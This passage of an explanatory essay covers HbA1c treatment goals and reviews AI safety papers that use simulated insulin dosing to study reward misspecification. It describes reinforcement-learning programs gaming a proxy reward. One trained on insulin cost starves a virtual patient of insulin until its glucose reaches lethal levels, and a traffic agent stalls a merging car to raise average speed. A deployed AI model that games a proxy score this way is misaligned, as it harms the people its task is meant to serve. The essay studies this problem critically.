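There is much stronger evidence that doctors often failed to adjust treatment to the patient. *Treated glycosylated hemoglobin levels in individuals with diabetes mellitus vary little* (McAlister, Youngson and Eurich, 2016) covered 191,590 commercially insured Americans who developed diabetes between 2004 and 2009. HbA1c was below 7% in 66.1% of otherwise healthy patients and in 65.8% of those with three or more chronic conditions. Early in the disease, metformin alone may be enough to reach a low HbA1c, and it rarely causes low blood sugar, so these percentages don't measure how many patients were overtreated.

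A 2015 study by Lipska and colleagues also looked at the drugs people took. It used national survey data from 2001 to 2010 on 1,288 Americans aged 65 or over with diabetes. About 62% had an HbA1c below 7%, and 55% of those took insulin or a sulfonylurea, which can cause severe hypoglycemia. Roughly a third of the whole group therefore had a low HbA1c while taking one of these drugs. The proportions were similar in healthy people and in those in very poor health. The study can't show that quality measures caused this pattern, because guidelines recommended an HbA1c below 7% for most adults over the same period.

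In an Italian study, *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* (2020), Orsi, Bonora and colleagues followed 15,656 people with type 2 diabetes for about seven years. They assigned each person an HbA1c goal after the fact, starting at 6.5% and adding half a percentage point for each of four risks: age over 70, diabetes for more than ten years, advanced complications, and severe other illness. A 75-year-old with twelve years of diabetes and no other risk would have a goal of 7.5%.

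By this standard, 29.5% of patients were more than half a percentage point below their goal. Those who took insulin, a sulfonylurea or a related tablet had a 10% higher death rate than similarly treated people who were on target (confidence interval 1 to 22%). Patients below their goal who did not take these drugs had no extra risk. Illness can lower HbA1c through weight loss, but if illness alone explained the higher death rate, it should have appeared in both groups. The comparison is observational, however, and the patients on these drugs were older and had more complications.

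Doctors seldom reduce treatment for older patients whose HbA1c is low. In 2015 Jeremy Sussman and colleagues studied US veterans aged 70 or over who were taking glucose-lowering drugs other than metformin alone. Doctors reduced treatment within six months for 27% of those with an HbA1c below 6.0% and 21% of those between 6.0% and 6.4%. Researchers know less about what happens to patients after a reduction. Doctors are more likely to reduce treatment when a patient's health is declining, so a simple comparison would make the reduction look more dangerous than it is.

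HbA1c is also a poor measure of whether reducing diabetes treatment has worked, because it usually rises afterward. An otherwise healthy 74-year-old whose HbA1c rises from 6.4% to 7.7% after stopping a sulfonylurea may be safer, but in England the practice loses credit for that patient.

### Which goal should a doctor set?

The guidelines quoted in the National Quality Forum application already disagreed before ACCORD. The American Diabetes Association set a general goal of below 7%, an association of endocrinologists advised 6.5% or less, and the American College of Physicians called a level below 7% reasonable "for many but not all patients". The trials then moved the field towards goals set for each patient, which Orsi and colleagues describe as ranging from below 6.5% to below 8.5%. To set a goal, the doctor weighs life expectancy, how long the patient has had diabetes, complications,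 the danger from hypoglycemia, and what the patient wants and can manage.

According to NCQA's summary of its 2026 standards, the American Diabetes Association considers an HbA1c goal below 7% appropriate for many non-pregnant adults, provided they don't have severe hypoglycemia or episodes of low blood sugar that affect their health or quality of life. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0575* reports that in 2019 the association gave this goal its top evidence grade, "less stringent" goals such as below 8% a lower grade, and goals such as below 6.5% the lowest of the three. In recent editions, the association has also set looser goals for older people with several chronic illnesses. For older people in very poor health, it advises doctors to avoid relying on HbA1c and to focus on preventing low blood sugar and symptoms of high blood sugar.

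In 2018 the American College of Physicians advised doctors to aim for an HbA1c between 7% and 8% in most patients with type 2 diabetes. It told them to consider reducing drug treatment in anyone below 6.5%. For people with a life expectancy under ten years, it advised against any HbA1c target and recommended treating symptoms. Its main reason was that the large trials aiming for about 7% or lower had not consistently reduced deaths or large-vessel disease and had caused more hypoglycemia and weight gain.

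The American Diabetes Association and three other specialist groups objected that the college had ignored the legacy effect, which matters most to newly diagnosed patients. They also argued that it had given too little weight to newer drugs that protect the heart and rarely cause low blood sugar.

The American Diabetes Association and the American College of Physicians largely agree on frail patients. They differ mainly over people in their forties to sixties with recent type 2 diabetes. UKPDS is almost a direct test of their goals for this group, since its arms ended up near 7% and 8%. Its long-term benefits support the association's lower goal, but the major episodes of low blood sugar among its insulin patients support the college's concern about harm from older drugs. A goal below 7% burdens patients much less when their drugs seldom cause low blood sugar, so the right goal depends partly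 on the drug. The association now recommends SGLT2 inhibitors or GLP-1 drugs for many people with heart or kidney disease, whatever their HbA1c.

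## What do insulin-dosing simulators count as the true reward?

A doctor working towards an HbA1c target can still ease off if a patient is frail, but a reinforcement-learning program that doses insulin responds only to the score its designers give it, so the choice of score matters even more. Several AI safety papers use simulated diabetes to study what happens when a program trains on one score and its designers care about another. The papers differ on which score they treat as the true reward.

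In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Training changes its policy, the rule that links observations to actions, to increase the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. A simulator lets researchers calculate both the proxy reward and the true reward.

### The virtual patient

Most of this work builds on UVA/Padova, a simulator of type 1 diabetes developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations describe how glucose moves from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood and then to the tissues that respond to it. Each virtual patient is a set of values for the constants in those equations, such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin.

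In a typical run, the virtual patient eats meals and a simulated sensor reports glucose, with some error, every five minutes. The program uses the last four hours of readings and doses to choose the next insulin dose. A run may last 5,760 steps, or twenty days.

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing automatic insulin-dosing programs before human trials. Machine-learning papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", but the FDA did not accept a good simulated result as evidence that a program is safe for patients, and it did not endorse any reward function.

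Jinyu Xie wrote a free Python version, simglucose, with 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults). Users can supply their own reward function, according to the software's description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. By default, the reward at each step is the fall in a glycemic risk score since the previous step.

Under this default, if a patient's risk goes from 2 to 30 to 50 and back to 2 during a dangerous low, the rewards are −28, −20 and +48. They add up to zero, the same total as for a patient whose risk stayed at 2 throughout. A program can still learn to avoid the low because later rewards usually count for slightly less during training, but the unweighted total would be useless for judging how well the program had done.

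The simulator models glucose and insulin but not eye disease, heart attacks or deaths from complications, so whatever researchers call the true reward has to be calculated from glucose readings and insulin doses.

### Turning glucose into a penalty

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used a risk formula that Magni proposed in 2007. For a glucose reading G in mg/dL, it is

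risk = 10 × [3.35506 × ((ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The reward is the negative of this risk. For a reading of 60, ln G is 4.094, and raising it to the power 0.8353 gives 3.246. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.547, and multiplying by 3.35506 gives −1.836. Squaring that and multiplying by ten gives a risk of 33.7, so the reward is −33.7.

The risk formula's constants are for glucose in mg/dL, but *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same constants and labels glucose as millimoles per litre. The risk is zero at a reading of about 139, which is a sensible level in mg/dL, but 139 millimoles per litre would be about 2,500 mg/dL.

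The other usual formula, from Boris Kovatchev and colleagues, has the same form with different constants, 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]², and reaches zero at about 112 mg/dL. The table compares the formulas at the glucose levels of the two patients with identical HbA1c (one steady at 154, the other alternating between 60 and 248) and at the edges of the usual target range.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Magni risk | Kovatchev risk |
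|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.7 | 13.6 |
| 70 | 22.3 | 7.8 |
| 154 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 180 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 248 | 15.3 | 22.0 |

Both formulas distinguish the two patients. The steady patient has a Magni risk of 0.5, and the alternating one averages 24.5. But the formulas rank the alternating patient's two levels in opposite order. By Magni's formula, 60 is more than twice as bad as 248, and a reading of 70 is as bad as one of 280. By Kovatchev's, 248 is worse than 60, and 70 and 180 are about equally bad.

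A program that trains on Magni's formula will therefore keep glucose higher, to avoid lows, than one that trains on Kovatchev's. By the ADAG conversion, a patient held at the glucose level with zero risk would have an HbA1c of about 6.5% under Magni's formula and 5.5% under Kovatchev's. Both formulas are called "glycemic risk", so a reader can't tell from that phrase alone which one a paper used.

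Fox and colleagues trained their programs on 30 simulated patients, with more than 2.1 million hours of data. Compared with the baseline control algorithms, reinforcement learning cut median risk from 8.34 to 4.24 and total time in hypoglycemia from 4,610 days to 6. When meals came at more predictable times, average risk fell by up to a further 24%. These improvements in simulated patients are large, but the researchers judged the program by the same kind of risk it was trained on, so the comparison could not reveal a gap between proxy and true reward.

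### Pan and colleagues: money as the true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, set out to create such gaps in four simulated environments, including the one from Fox and colleagues. They paired each true reward with one or more flawed proxies, nine pairs in all, and trained programs of different sizes on each proxy to see whether more capable ones did worse on the true reward. When a program raises its score in a way its designers did not want, this is called reward hacking. In their traffic simulation, for example, larger models learned to stop a car that was trying to join a motorway. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway no longer slowed down, but the stopped car never joined it.

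In the glucose environment, the proxy is glycemic risk and the true reward is the expected cost of the treatment in money. Pan and colleagues reason that a patient with little money may choose the cheapest plan over the one with the least risk. The cost has two parts: insulin, at $0.32 a unit, and emergency visits for hypoglycemia, at an average of $1,350 each. In symbols,

expected cost = $0.32 × units of insulin + $1,350 × expected visits

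Larger models reduced the risk of hypoglycemia more than smaller ones did, but they gave more insulin, and the total cost went up. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because the proxy improved while the true reward got worse. The true reward fell gradually as the models got larger. In the other four misaligned pairs, out of nine in total, it fell suddenly once the models passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They do not give the amount of extra insulin or the number of visits avoided in their text.

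One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin ($1,350 / $0.32 = 4,219). If a larger model gives a patient two extra units a day, the insulin costs about $234 more a year. By this measure, the extra insulin is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one emergency visit every 5.8 years. Preventing one every ten years would count as a loss, although most patients would probably pay $2,340 over those ten years to avoid an episode of low blood sugar that sent them to hospital.

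The comparison also depends on the prices used. If insulin cost half as much, one visit would cost the same as about 8,400 units of insulin, and the larger model might score higher on the true reward with the same doses.

Pan and colleagues have a real problem in mind, since some Americans take less insulin than they need because of its price. But this is a reason to include cost alongside health in the true reward, not to replace health with cost. Their pandemic environment does combine them, with a true reward that covers health, economic and political effects and a proxy that leaves out the political ones.

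The paper's text clearly states that the true reward is money, and the experiment makes sense only on that reading. But a reader who looked only at the summary table could easily conclude that the true reward was health. The table gives the objective in the glucose environment as "minimize health risk" and describes the flaw as "risk in place of cost". If the objective were to minimize health risk, training on risk would not be a flaw.

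The cost formula has a more serious problem if a program trains on it directly, because the published prices cover insulin and visits for low glucose but nothing for high glucose. The cheapest plan for a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes would be to give no insulin, since that costs nothing and avoids lows caused by treatment. Pan and colleagues did not train on cost, so their results don't show this problem.

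### Laidlaw and colleagues: health as the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the glucose environment from Pan and colleagues but reverses the roles of health risk and cost. Its true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and the proxy used for training puts the monetary cost of insulin first.

They also wanted a precise definition of reward hacking. It can't simply mean that training on one score makes another worse, because any unrelated or opposite score would do that, and nobody would call such a score a proxy. Their solution is to start from a base policy, which is some reasonable existing way of behaving. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces:

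E[ (P − mean of P) / (SD of P) × (R − mean of R) / (SD of R) ] = r, with r above 0

Here P is the proxy reward, R is the true reward, SD is the standard deviation, and the average E runs over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy trained on P earns less true reward than the base policy does:

true reward of the trained policy < true reward of the base policy

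Under this definition, a program isn't reward hacking if it does at least as well as the base policy, even if it falls short of the best possible result. A poor base policy therefore makes the test easy to pass.

For glucose, the base policy imitates a PID controller, which sets the insulin dose from the gap between current glucose and the target, how long the gap has lasted, and how fast it is changing. Laidlaw and colleagues found that cost and health risk correlated in the expected direction under this policy, probably because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so costs tend to be higher when health risk is higher. But the high glucose causes the higher insulin dose, and a program that saves money by cutting insulin makes glucose worse. Much of the link between insulin dose and death in ACCORD arose in a similar way.

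The scores below are medians over five training runs, in thousands, and higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The last column divides each score by 5,760, assuming the score is a plain sum over a twenty-day run.

| How the program was trained | True reward (thousands) | Average penalty per reading |
|---|---|---|
| On the true reward | −43.4 | 7.5 |
| On the proxy, with a penalty for reaching unusual situations | −47.6 | 8.3 |
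| Base policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| On the proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 | 13.0 |
| On the proxy alone | −599.0 | 104.0 |

The program trained on the proxy alone did about eight times worse than the base policy, so it was reward hacking under the definition. The health measure is probably the Magni formula from the original environment. If so, a steady glucose of about 640 mg/dL would produce the program's average penalty of 104. A steady glucose of about 32 mg/dL would produce the same penalty, but very high glucose is more likely because the program was saving on insulin. No real person with type 1 diabetes could survive twenty days at that level without emergency treatment.

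One would expect this result if the cheapest plan is to give almost no insulin. Whether the program counts as a failure also depends on which measure is labeled the true reward. If the proxy here is the same cost that Pan and colleagues used, the program would be a great success under their definition. Pan and colleagues counted larger models as misaligned because those models spent more on insulin to prevent low blood sugar, but Laidlaw and colleagues would probably count them as improvements.

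### Staying close to known behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a way of preventing reward hacking. The correlation between proxy and true reward holds only in situations that the base policy produces, so they penalize the program for straying from those situations. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations:

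improvement in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D)]

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. With a correlation of 0.6, a program that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1 must raise the true reward by at least (1 − 0.8) / 0.6, or a third of a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, the same gain in the proxy does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward, because the lower bound falls to −1.

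The glucose environment shows why D should compare situations and not just doses. Companies that train chatbots usually penalize a model for actions the base policy would seldom choose. An insulin program can avoid that penalty at every step by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy would, but the shortfall builds up over many hours and glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In the table, penalizing unusual doses returned the program to roughly the base policy's level, while penalizing unusual situations recovered most of the possible gain (25.0 of 29.2 thousand points).

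The method needs a decent base policy, which insulin dosing has because engineers have worked on controllers for decades. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by the true reward it produced, which a designer could not do without being able to measure that reward.

### Later papers with the same pairing

Later work has kept health as the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the glucose proxy as the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and the true reward as a standard measure of health risk. The paper's method learns a correction to the proxy from preferences between pairs of simulated runs, one from the program and one from a weaker reference policy.

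Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated those preferences from the health-risk formula, with some randomness, instead of asking patients or doctors. Expert labels would have cost too much. This common shortcut is a reasonable way to test the method, but it means the repaired reward can at best recover the formula.

The repaired reward produced better glucose control than the reference policy and did at least as well as the competing methods. But when training continued for longer than the researchers had used while repairing the reward, results eventually got worse in the glucose environment, though not in the traffic or pandemic environments. The correction was probably good enough for the behavior the program had shown up to then, but not for the behavior it found with more training.

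*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also uses the patient's expected cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. It builds on the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues but doesn't assume that a single proxy is the right one. Its method trains against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy. Across five environments, it did better in the worst case than the earlier method. This protects against errors in the proxy, but it can't show whether the health formula measures health well.

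Several papers use the same pairing, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the papers build on one another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built largely on code from Laidlaw and colleagues, who took the environment from Pan and colleagues, who took it from Fox and colleagues. Health risk is certainly a more defensible true reward than money alone, but the papers test methods for training programs and assume the formula for health.

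Other work uses simulated diabetes to study safety directly and judges programs on several measures. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether programs stay safe with virtual patients whose bodies respond differently from those in training. It adds a "shield" that forecasts risk and checks the program's actions as it runs. Across 72 experimental settings, the shield raised time in range by up to 14% for strong programs and lowered risk and glucose variability. Reporting the three measures separately makes it harder for a gain on one to hide a loss on another, though the simulator calculates all three from glucose alone.

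## What does the diabetes evidence say about these true rewards?

Researchers calculate the simulators' true rewards from simulated glucose readings or short-term costs, which are surrogates for patient outcomes. A surrogate can fail when treatment targets it aggressively. In the ACCORD trial, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c but increased deaths. A high true reward therefore doesn't establish that a program would help patients.

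The conclusion is right but weaker than it sounds, because a score can be fair evidence of benefit without establishing it. In type 1 diabetes, the disease most of these simulators model, the trials mostly support lowering glucose.

### Death at 200 mg/dL

The reward formulas clearly score glucose, and even "death" and "survival" stand for glucose thresholds. In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023), a run ends in "hypoglycemic death" when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL and in "hyperglycemic death" when it rises above 200. These limits are a convenient way to stop a run, but people with diabetes often pass 200 after a meal, and the DCCT's standard arm, at an HbA1c of about 9%, averaged roughly 212.

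Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a reward that "heavily prioritizes patient survival". It subtracts 15,000 points when glucose falls to 39 mg/dL or lower and adds 1,000 points for each five-minute step at zero risk, so 75 minutes at zero risk cancel the penalty for one such low.

### Surrogates for what?

A glycemic risk score is a surrogate under the FDA-NIH glossary's definition. It comes close to a clinical endpoint only at the extremes, since anyone with a blood sugar of 20 mg/dL is in immediate danger.

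Researchers also disagree about what the score represents. Pan and colleagues write that glycemic risk reflects the likelihood of an acute hypoglycemic episode. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their version the patient's "overall health risk". The narrower description is easier to defend, because overall health also depends on the eyes, kidneys and arteries, which the simulator doesn't model.

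The formulas also weigh lows against highs differently. Magni's and Kovatchev's rank 60 and 248 mg/dL in opposite order of severity. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses another formula, which penalizes steady readings of 60 and 248 about equally (1.5 and 1.4 points before scaling). Researchers could use the DCCT's finger-prick records to test which formula best predicts complications, as Lachin and colleagues used them to test time in range.

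Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, write that their score comes from "clinically important outcomes", meaning a glucose risk formula plus penalties for extreme readings. They add that a better score must mean more time in range, fewer runs that end early at extreme glucose, or both. Their formula for each ten-minute step is

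g = 15.09 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)²

reward = 10 × (5.1 − g) if g is below 5.1, and 5.1 − g otherwise

They attribute g to Magni, but the constants are Kovatchev's, apparently with one left unsquared. The larger problem is the factor of ten, which makes good readings count for far more than bad ones. A step at 112 mg/dL earns 51 points, a step at 150 earns 32, and a step at 40 loses only 19. A patient who spends 18 hours at 112 and six hours at 40 therefore averages 33.5 points a step (0.75 × 51 − 0.25 × 19), more than a patient who stays at 150 all day.

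In this invented case, the patient whose blood sugar is dangerously low for a quarter of the day gets a better score than the steady patient. Time in range is 75% for the first and 100% for the second, and neither run ends early, so a better score doesn't have to mean better control. A trained program may never behave this way, and Frost and colleagues also report time in range separately, which would reveal the problem.

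### Checking one surrogate against another

*Safety Generalization* makes a more serious attempt to validate its reward. Its researchers trained programs with eight algorithms and plotted each training run's average reward against its time in range. Higher reward went with more time in range, which they take as confirmation that the reward promotes good glucose control and doesn't exploit quirks of the simulator. They also compared the program's cost, a separate safety penalty, with a glycemic risk index, and report that lower cost went with lower risk. (The text calls that correlation negative, which would mean the reverse and is presumably a slip.)

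This comparison is a useful check for coding errors, but it can't show that the reward tracks patients' health, because time in range and the risk index come from the same simulated glucose as the reward. The reward also includes a bonus for taking no action between 70 and 180 mg/dL and a penalty for taking no action above 180, so time in range is partly built into it. Every program in the comparison had trained on that reward, and a program trained on something else might raise one measure and not the other.

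The researchers recognise part of this. They limit their claim about how the clinical measures move together to programs trained with their own reward and cost, and they report several measures to avoid relying on time in range alone. But validating the reward would require testing, at the trial level, whether differences in the score between treatments predict differences in patients' outcomes, as researchers have tried to do with HbA1c. That test can't be run in a simulator that doesn't include those outcomes.

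### What the simulators leave out

The largest omission is time. *Safety Generalization* trains on runs of one simulated day and tests on runs of seven. Frost and colleagues use 48-hour runs, and runs in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose environment last about twenty days. The DCCT followed its participants for an average of 6.5 years, and ACCORD's two arms had similar death rates for at least the first year. Even a perfect simulation of those patients would have shown no difference in deaths within twenty days.

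Body weight is fixed for each virtual patient, so the simulator cannot reproduce the 10 kg weight gain seen in more than a quarter of ACCORD's intensive arm. If the reward reflects the treatment's burden on the patient at all, it does so through a penalty the designers chose. In *Safety Generalization*, a five-unit insulin dose incurs a penalty of 0.03 points, while five minutes of good glucose without any action earns up to 0.2.

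These simulations also assume that patients always follow advice. *Safety Generalization* mentions partial adherence in its introduction but does not model it in its experiments. Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *GUIDE*, where a program can advise people to inject insulin or eat as often as once an hour. They built a separate glucose predictor for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes from that person's own records, and their best program kept simulated glucose in range 85% of the time. They call adherence a substantial, separate research problem and leave it for future work.

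Assuming that patients take every dose is reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator, but the simulator may then include few of the patients who matter most. ACCORD's excess deaths seemed to occur among people whose HbA1c stayed high despite intensive treatment, and missed doses are one possible reason it stayed high.

### ACCORD as a case of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking fits the ACCORD trial surprisingly well if the proxy reward is a lower HbA1c, the true reward is survival, and the base policy is the trial's standard treatment. The definition first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy. In the standard arm, each extra point of HbA1c was associated with 14% more deaths. Chance could explain that estimate, but it agrees with much larger cohorts. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy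 earns less true reward than the base policy. The intensive arm reached a lower HbA1c than the standard arm but had more deaths.

The correlation was weak, however. If HbA1c had a standard deviation of about one point among standard-arm patients, of whom 4% died, its correlation with death was only about 0.03 (0.04 × 0.14 / 0.196, where 0.196 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at 4%). The theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues prove guarantees a gain in true reward only if the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²) × D), where D measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. The gain in the proxy can never exceed √D, so with r at 0.03 it would have to be more than 99.9% of √D. The treatment would then have to change almost nothing about patients except what moves in step with HbA1c. ACCORD's intensive treatment also changed drugs, doses, weight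 and the rate of severe low blood sugar, so the theorem would have given no guarantee about deaths.

Whether ACCORD counts as reward hacking also depends on the outcome that plays the true reward:

| True reward | Standard arm | Intensive arm | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 4.0% died | 5.0% died | Yes |
| No severe hypoglycemia | 5.1% had an episode | 16.2% had an episode | Yes |
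| No MACE | 7.2% had an event | 6.9% had an event | No |
| No progression of retinopathy | 10.4% progressed | 7.3% progressed | No |

ACCORD's investigators chose major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE) as the primary outcome, and aiming for a lower HbA1c did no harm by that measure. Most people, however, would put survival first.

The comparison with reward hacking is weakest on the mechanism. Laidlaw and colleagues describe reward hacking as a correlation between proxy and true reward that breaks down when a program optimizes the proxy. Their programs reach unusual situations where the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low. In ACCORD, the correlation got stronger. Each extra point of HbA1c went with 66% more deaths in the intensive arm, and the extra deaths seemed to occur among people whose HbA1c stayed high. So ACCORD meets the formal definition of reward hacking, but reaching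 a low HbA1c doesn't seem to have caused the extra deaths. Pushing for the target may instead have harmed the people who couldn't reach it.

The cause of the deaths in ACCORD is also unknown, and chance is still a possible explanation. Nobody can rerun the trial to check, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues could train each program five times and compare the results.

ACCORD is also a poor match because its patients had type 2 diabetes, while the simulator in the reward-hacking papers models type 1. The closest trial is the DCCT, whose intensive arm had far fewer complications and, two decades later, fewer deaths. If freedom from complications is the true reward, pursuing the proxy worked in the DCCT. The intensive arm also had more severe hypoglycemia, but the glycemic risk scores penalize low blood sugar directly, which HbA1c does not. They are therefore better training targets than HbA1c, the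 target ACCORD's doctors had.

In TGC-Fast, a computer program reached its glucose target in intensive care, but patients fared no better. That is a reason not to assume that better glucose control improves patient outcomes. Few of those patients had type 1 diabetes, though, and their stays were far too short for glucose to damage eyes or kidneys.

### What is a high score worth?

Large differences in the glucose scores probably track patients' health. The program that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the cost proxy alone had a score equivalent to a steady glucose of about 640 mg/dL, so we don't need a trial to know that the base policy was better.

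Small differences between the top programs are less informative. If the score is the Magni formula, the program trained on the true reward (7.5 per reading) scored the same as a patient held steady at 208 mg/dL, and the best program trained on the proxy (8.3) scored the same as one held at 213. That 5 mg/dL difference corresponds to less than 0.2 points of HbA1c. In drug trials, gaps that small have sometimes accompanied clear benefit and sometimes none, so the ranking of these two programs tells us little about which would be better for a patient.

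### Does the label matter to research on reward hacking?

Researchers who use these simulators can reasonably reply that they are studying what happens when a program trains on one score and its designers judge it by another. Any two scores will do, as long as the designers fix them in advance. Pan and colleagues found that larger models raised the proxy and lowered the true reward, and that finding about the two formulas doesn't depend on what doctors think of them. The theorem holds for any proxy and true reward that correlate under the base policy. Another environment in *Correlated Proxies* is a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and it serves the same purpose without modeling the harvest.

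The reply works fully for the theorem and mostly for the experiments. Pan and colleagues also report that reward hacking occurred even where the proxy and true reward correlated strongly, a result about optimization that better medicine wouldn't change. They measured the correlation over 30 simulated runs, once early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward, and it was negative for only one traffic task.

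The label matters when researchers draw conclusions about the world. Both papers present their environments as realistic and mention healthcare or other safety-critical uses as motivation. How often and how severely reward hacking will occur in medicine depends on whether the pairs of scores resemble those that hospitals and companies would use. A proxy that rewards saving money on insulin even as a patient's glucose reaches lethal levels demonstrates the problem clearly, but few designers would choose it for a real pump. The glycemic risk score is a more plausible choice. Pan and colleagues used it as their proxy, but they judged the result by the cost of treatment, not the patient's health.

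Laidlaw and colleagues met this problem in their chatbot environment, where the true reward was a larger model that scores responses. They didn't train a program on that reward because they found that it, too, could be hacked with enough optimization. They did train on the glucose score, and they present the result as an upper limit on performance, though it is only an upper limit on the score. The glucose formula raises the same question, but the simulator has no outcome that could show whether optimizing the formula hard enough would eventually hurt a patient.

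### Models that predict complications

Passing a program's results to a model that predicts complications would be an obvious improvement. The best-known such model is the UKPDS Outcomes Model. *Using QALYs as an Outcome for Assessing Global Prediction Accuracy* explains that its second version draws on data from all 5,102 UKPDS participants and up to ten years of follow-up after the trial. For each simulated year, its 13 linked equations estimate a person's chance of events such as heart attack, stroke, blindness, amputation, kidney failure and death. The results can be used to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life and give less weight to years in poor health. A reward in those units would cover much of what the glucose simulators leave out.

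But the model takes HbA1c as an input. Linking it to a dosing simulator would turn glucose into HbA1c and HbA1c into predicted events, using associations from people who enrolled between 1977 and 1991. In the model, a higher HbA1c raises the risk of heart attack and stroke, which in turn raise the risk of death, so lowering HbA1c alone can only reduce the predicted risk. Given only ACCORD's HbA1c results, the model would have predicted fewer deaths in the intensive arm. *Estimating the risk of cardiovascular outcomes and all‐cause mortality* (Coleman, Adler and colleagues, 2025) doesn't list hypoglycemia among the inputs either, so as a reward the model would lack the main advantage of the glycemic risk scores.

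That paper tested the model on two drug trials, TECOS and EXSCEL. EXSCEL compared a weekly GLP-1 drug, exenatide, with placebo in 14,752 people with type 2 diabetes. The model overestimated deaths in the placebo groups, predicting 15.5% in TECOS, where 7.3% died, and 12.2% in EXSCEL, where 7.9% died. Coleman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it accurately simulated the relative risks between treatment groups. The relative risks were easy to match in TECOS, where sitagliptin made no difference. In EXSCEL, deaths were 13% lower on exenatide, but the model predicted a reduction of only 2%.

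The same team examined that gap in *Impact of changes in conventional risk factors* (Coleman, Adler and colleagues, 2025). They gave the model each participant's measured HbA1c, weight, blood pressure and other risk factors over time. Changes in these risk factors accounted for 15% of the fall in deaths and 29% of the fall in MACE, although the fall in MACE was small enough to be due to chance. A true reward built on this model would not have captured most of exenatide's apparent benefit, nor would it capture a harm that did not act through the model's risk factors.

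Agreement among several such models would add little evidence, because many of them share the same risk equations. *Decision models in type 2 diabetes mellitus* counts eleven models that simulate yearly changes in risk factors such as HbA1c, which then affect the simulated complications. *Estimating Risk Factor Time Paths Among People With Type 2 Diabetes* reports that 10 of the 12 models in a recent Mount Hood Diabetes Challenge, where modelling teams compare their results, used the UKPDS risk equations.

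For type 1 diabetes, the DCCT and its follow-up, EDIC, are the natural source of equations. These equations would probably also depend heavily on HbA1c, which statistically accounted for more than 90% of the DCCT's benefit. That is a better foundation than UKPDS offers for type 2, but a model built on them would still assume that a new dosing program affects patients only through the model's inputs.

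### Learning from what happened to patients

A program could instead learn from records of real patients and their outcomes. The first obstacle is that these outcomes are rare. ACCORD recorded 460 deaths among 10,251 people. Over three and a half years, a pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes about 368,000 decisions for one person, and a death at the end provides almost no information about which of them mattered.

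Confounding is the other obstacle. Doctors in ACCORD gave more insulin to sicker people, so a program trained on the unadjusted records would treat insulin as a cause of death.

Frost and colleagues found another problem in how researchers prepare such records. Nurses and doctors act at irregular times, but researchers usually average the data into regular blocks, often of four hours. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, staff typically raised the dose 14 minutes after a high reading, so the reading and the response usually fell into the same block. The standard method then treats the response as if it came before the reading. Even with one-hour blocks, this happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

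To test how averaging affects a trained program, the researchers generated records from 30 virtual patients and trained three algorithms on the original and the averaged versions. Every program trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had produced the records. When the researchers estimated performance from the averaged records alone, as most studies do, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs' results in the simulator. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because the simulated decisions came at random times unrelated to the patient's condition. The programs also learned from the glucose score, not from deaths or complications.

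A review of 50 studies that trained health programs on past records found that 45 had tested the programs only on past records, and three had tried them in a prospective human trial. For insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes, such trials can measure outcomes that matter to patients without running for decades, because severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis can occur within months. In the QWINT-5 trial, 10% of patients on weekly insulin had severe hypoglycemia, compared with 3% on daily insulin. A trial with about 190 people in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.
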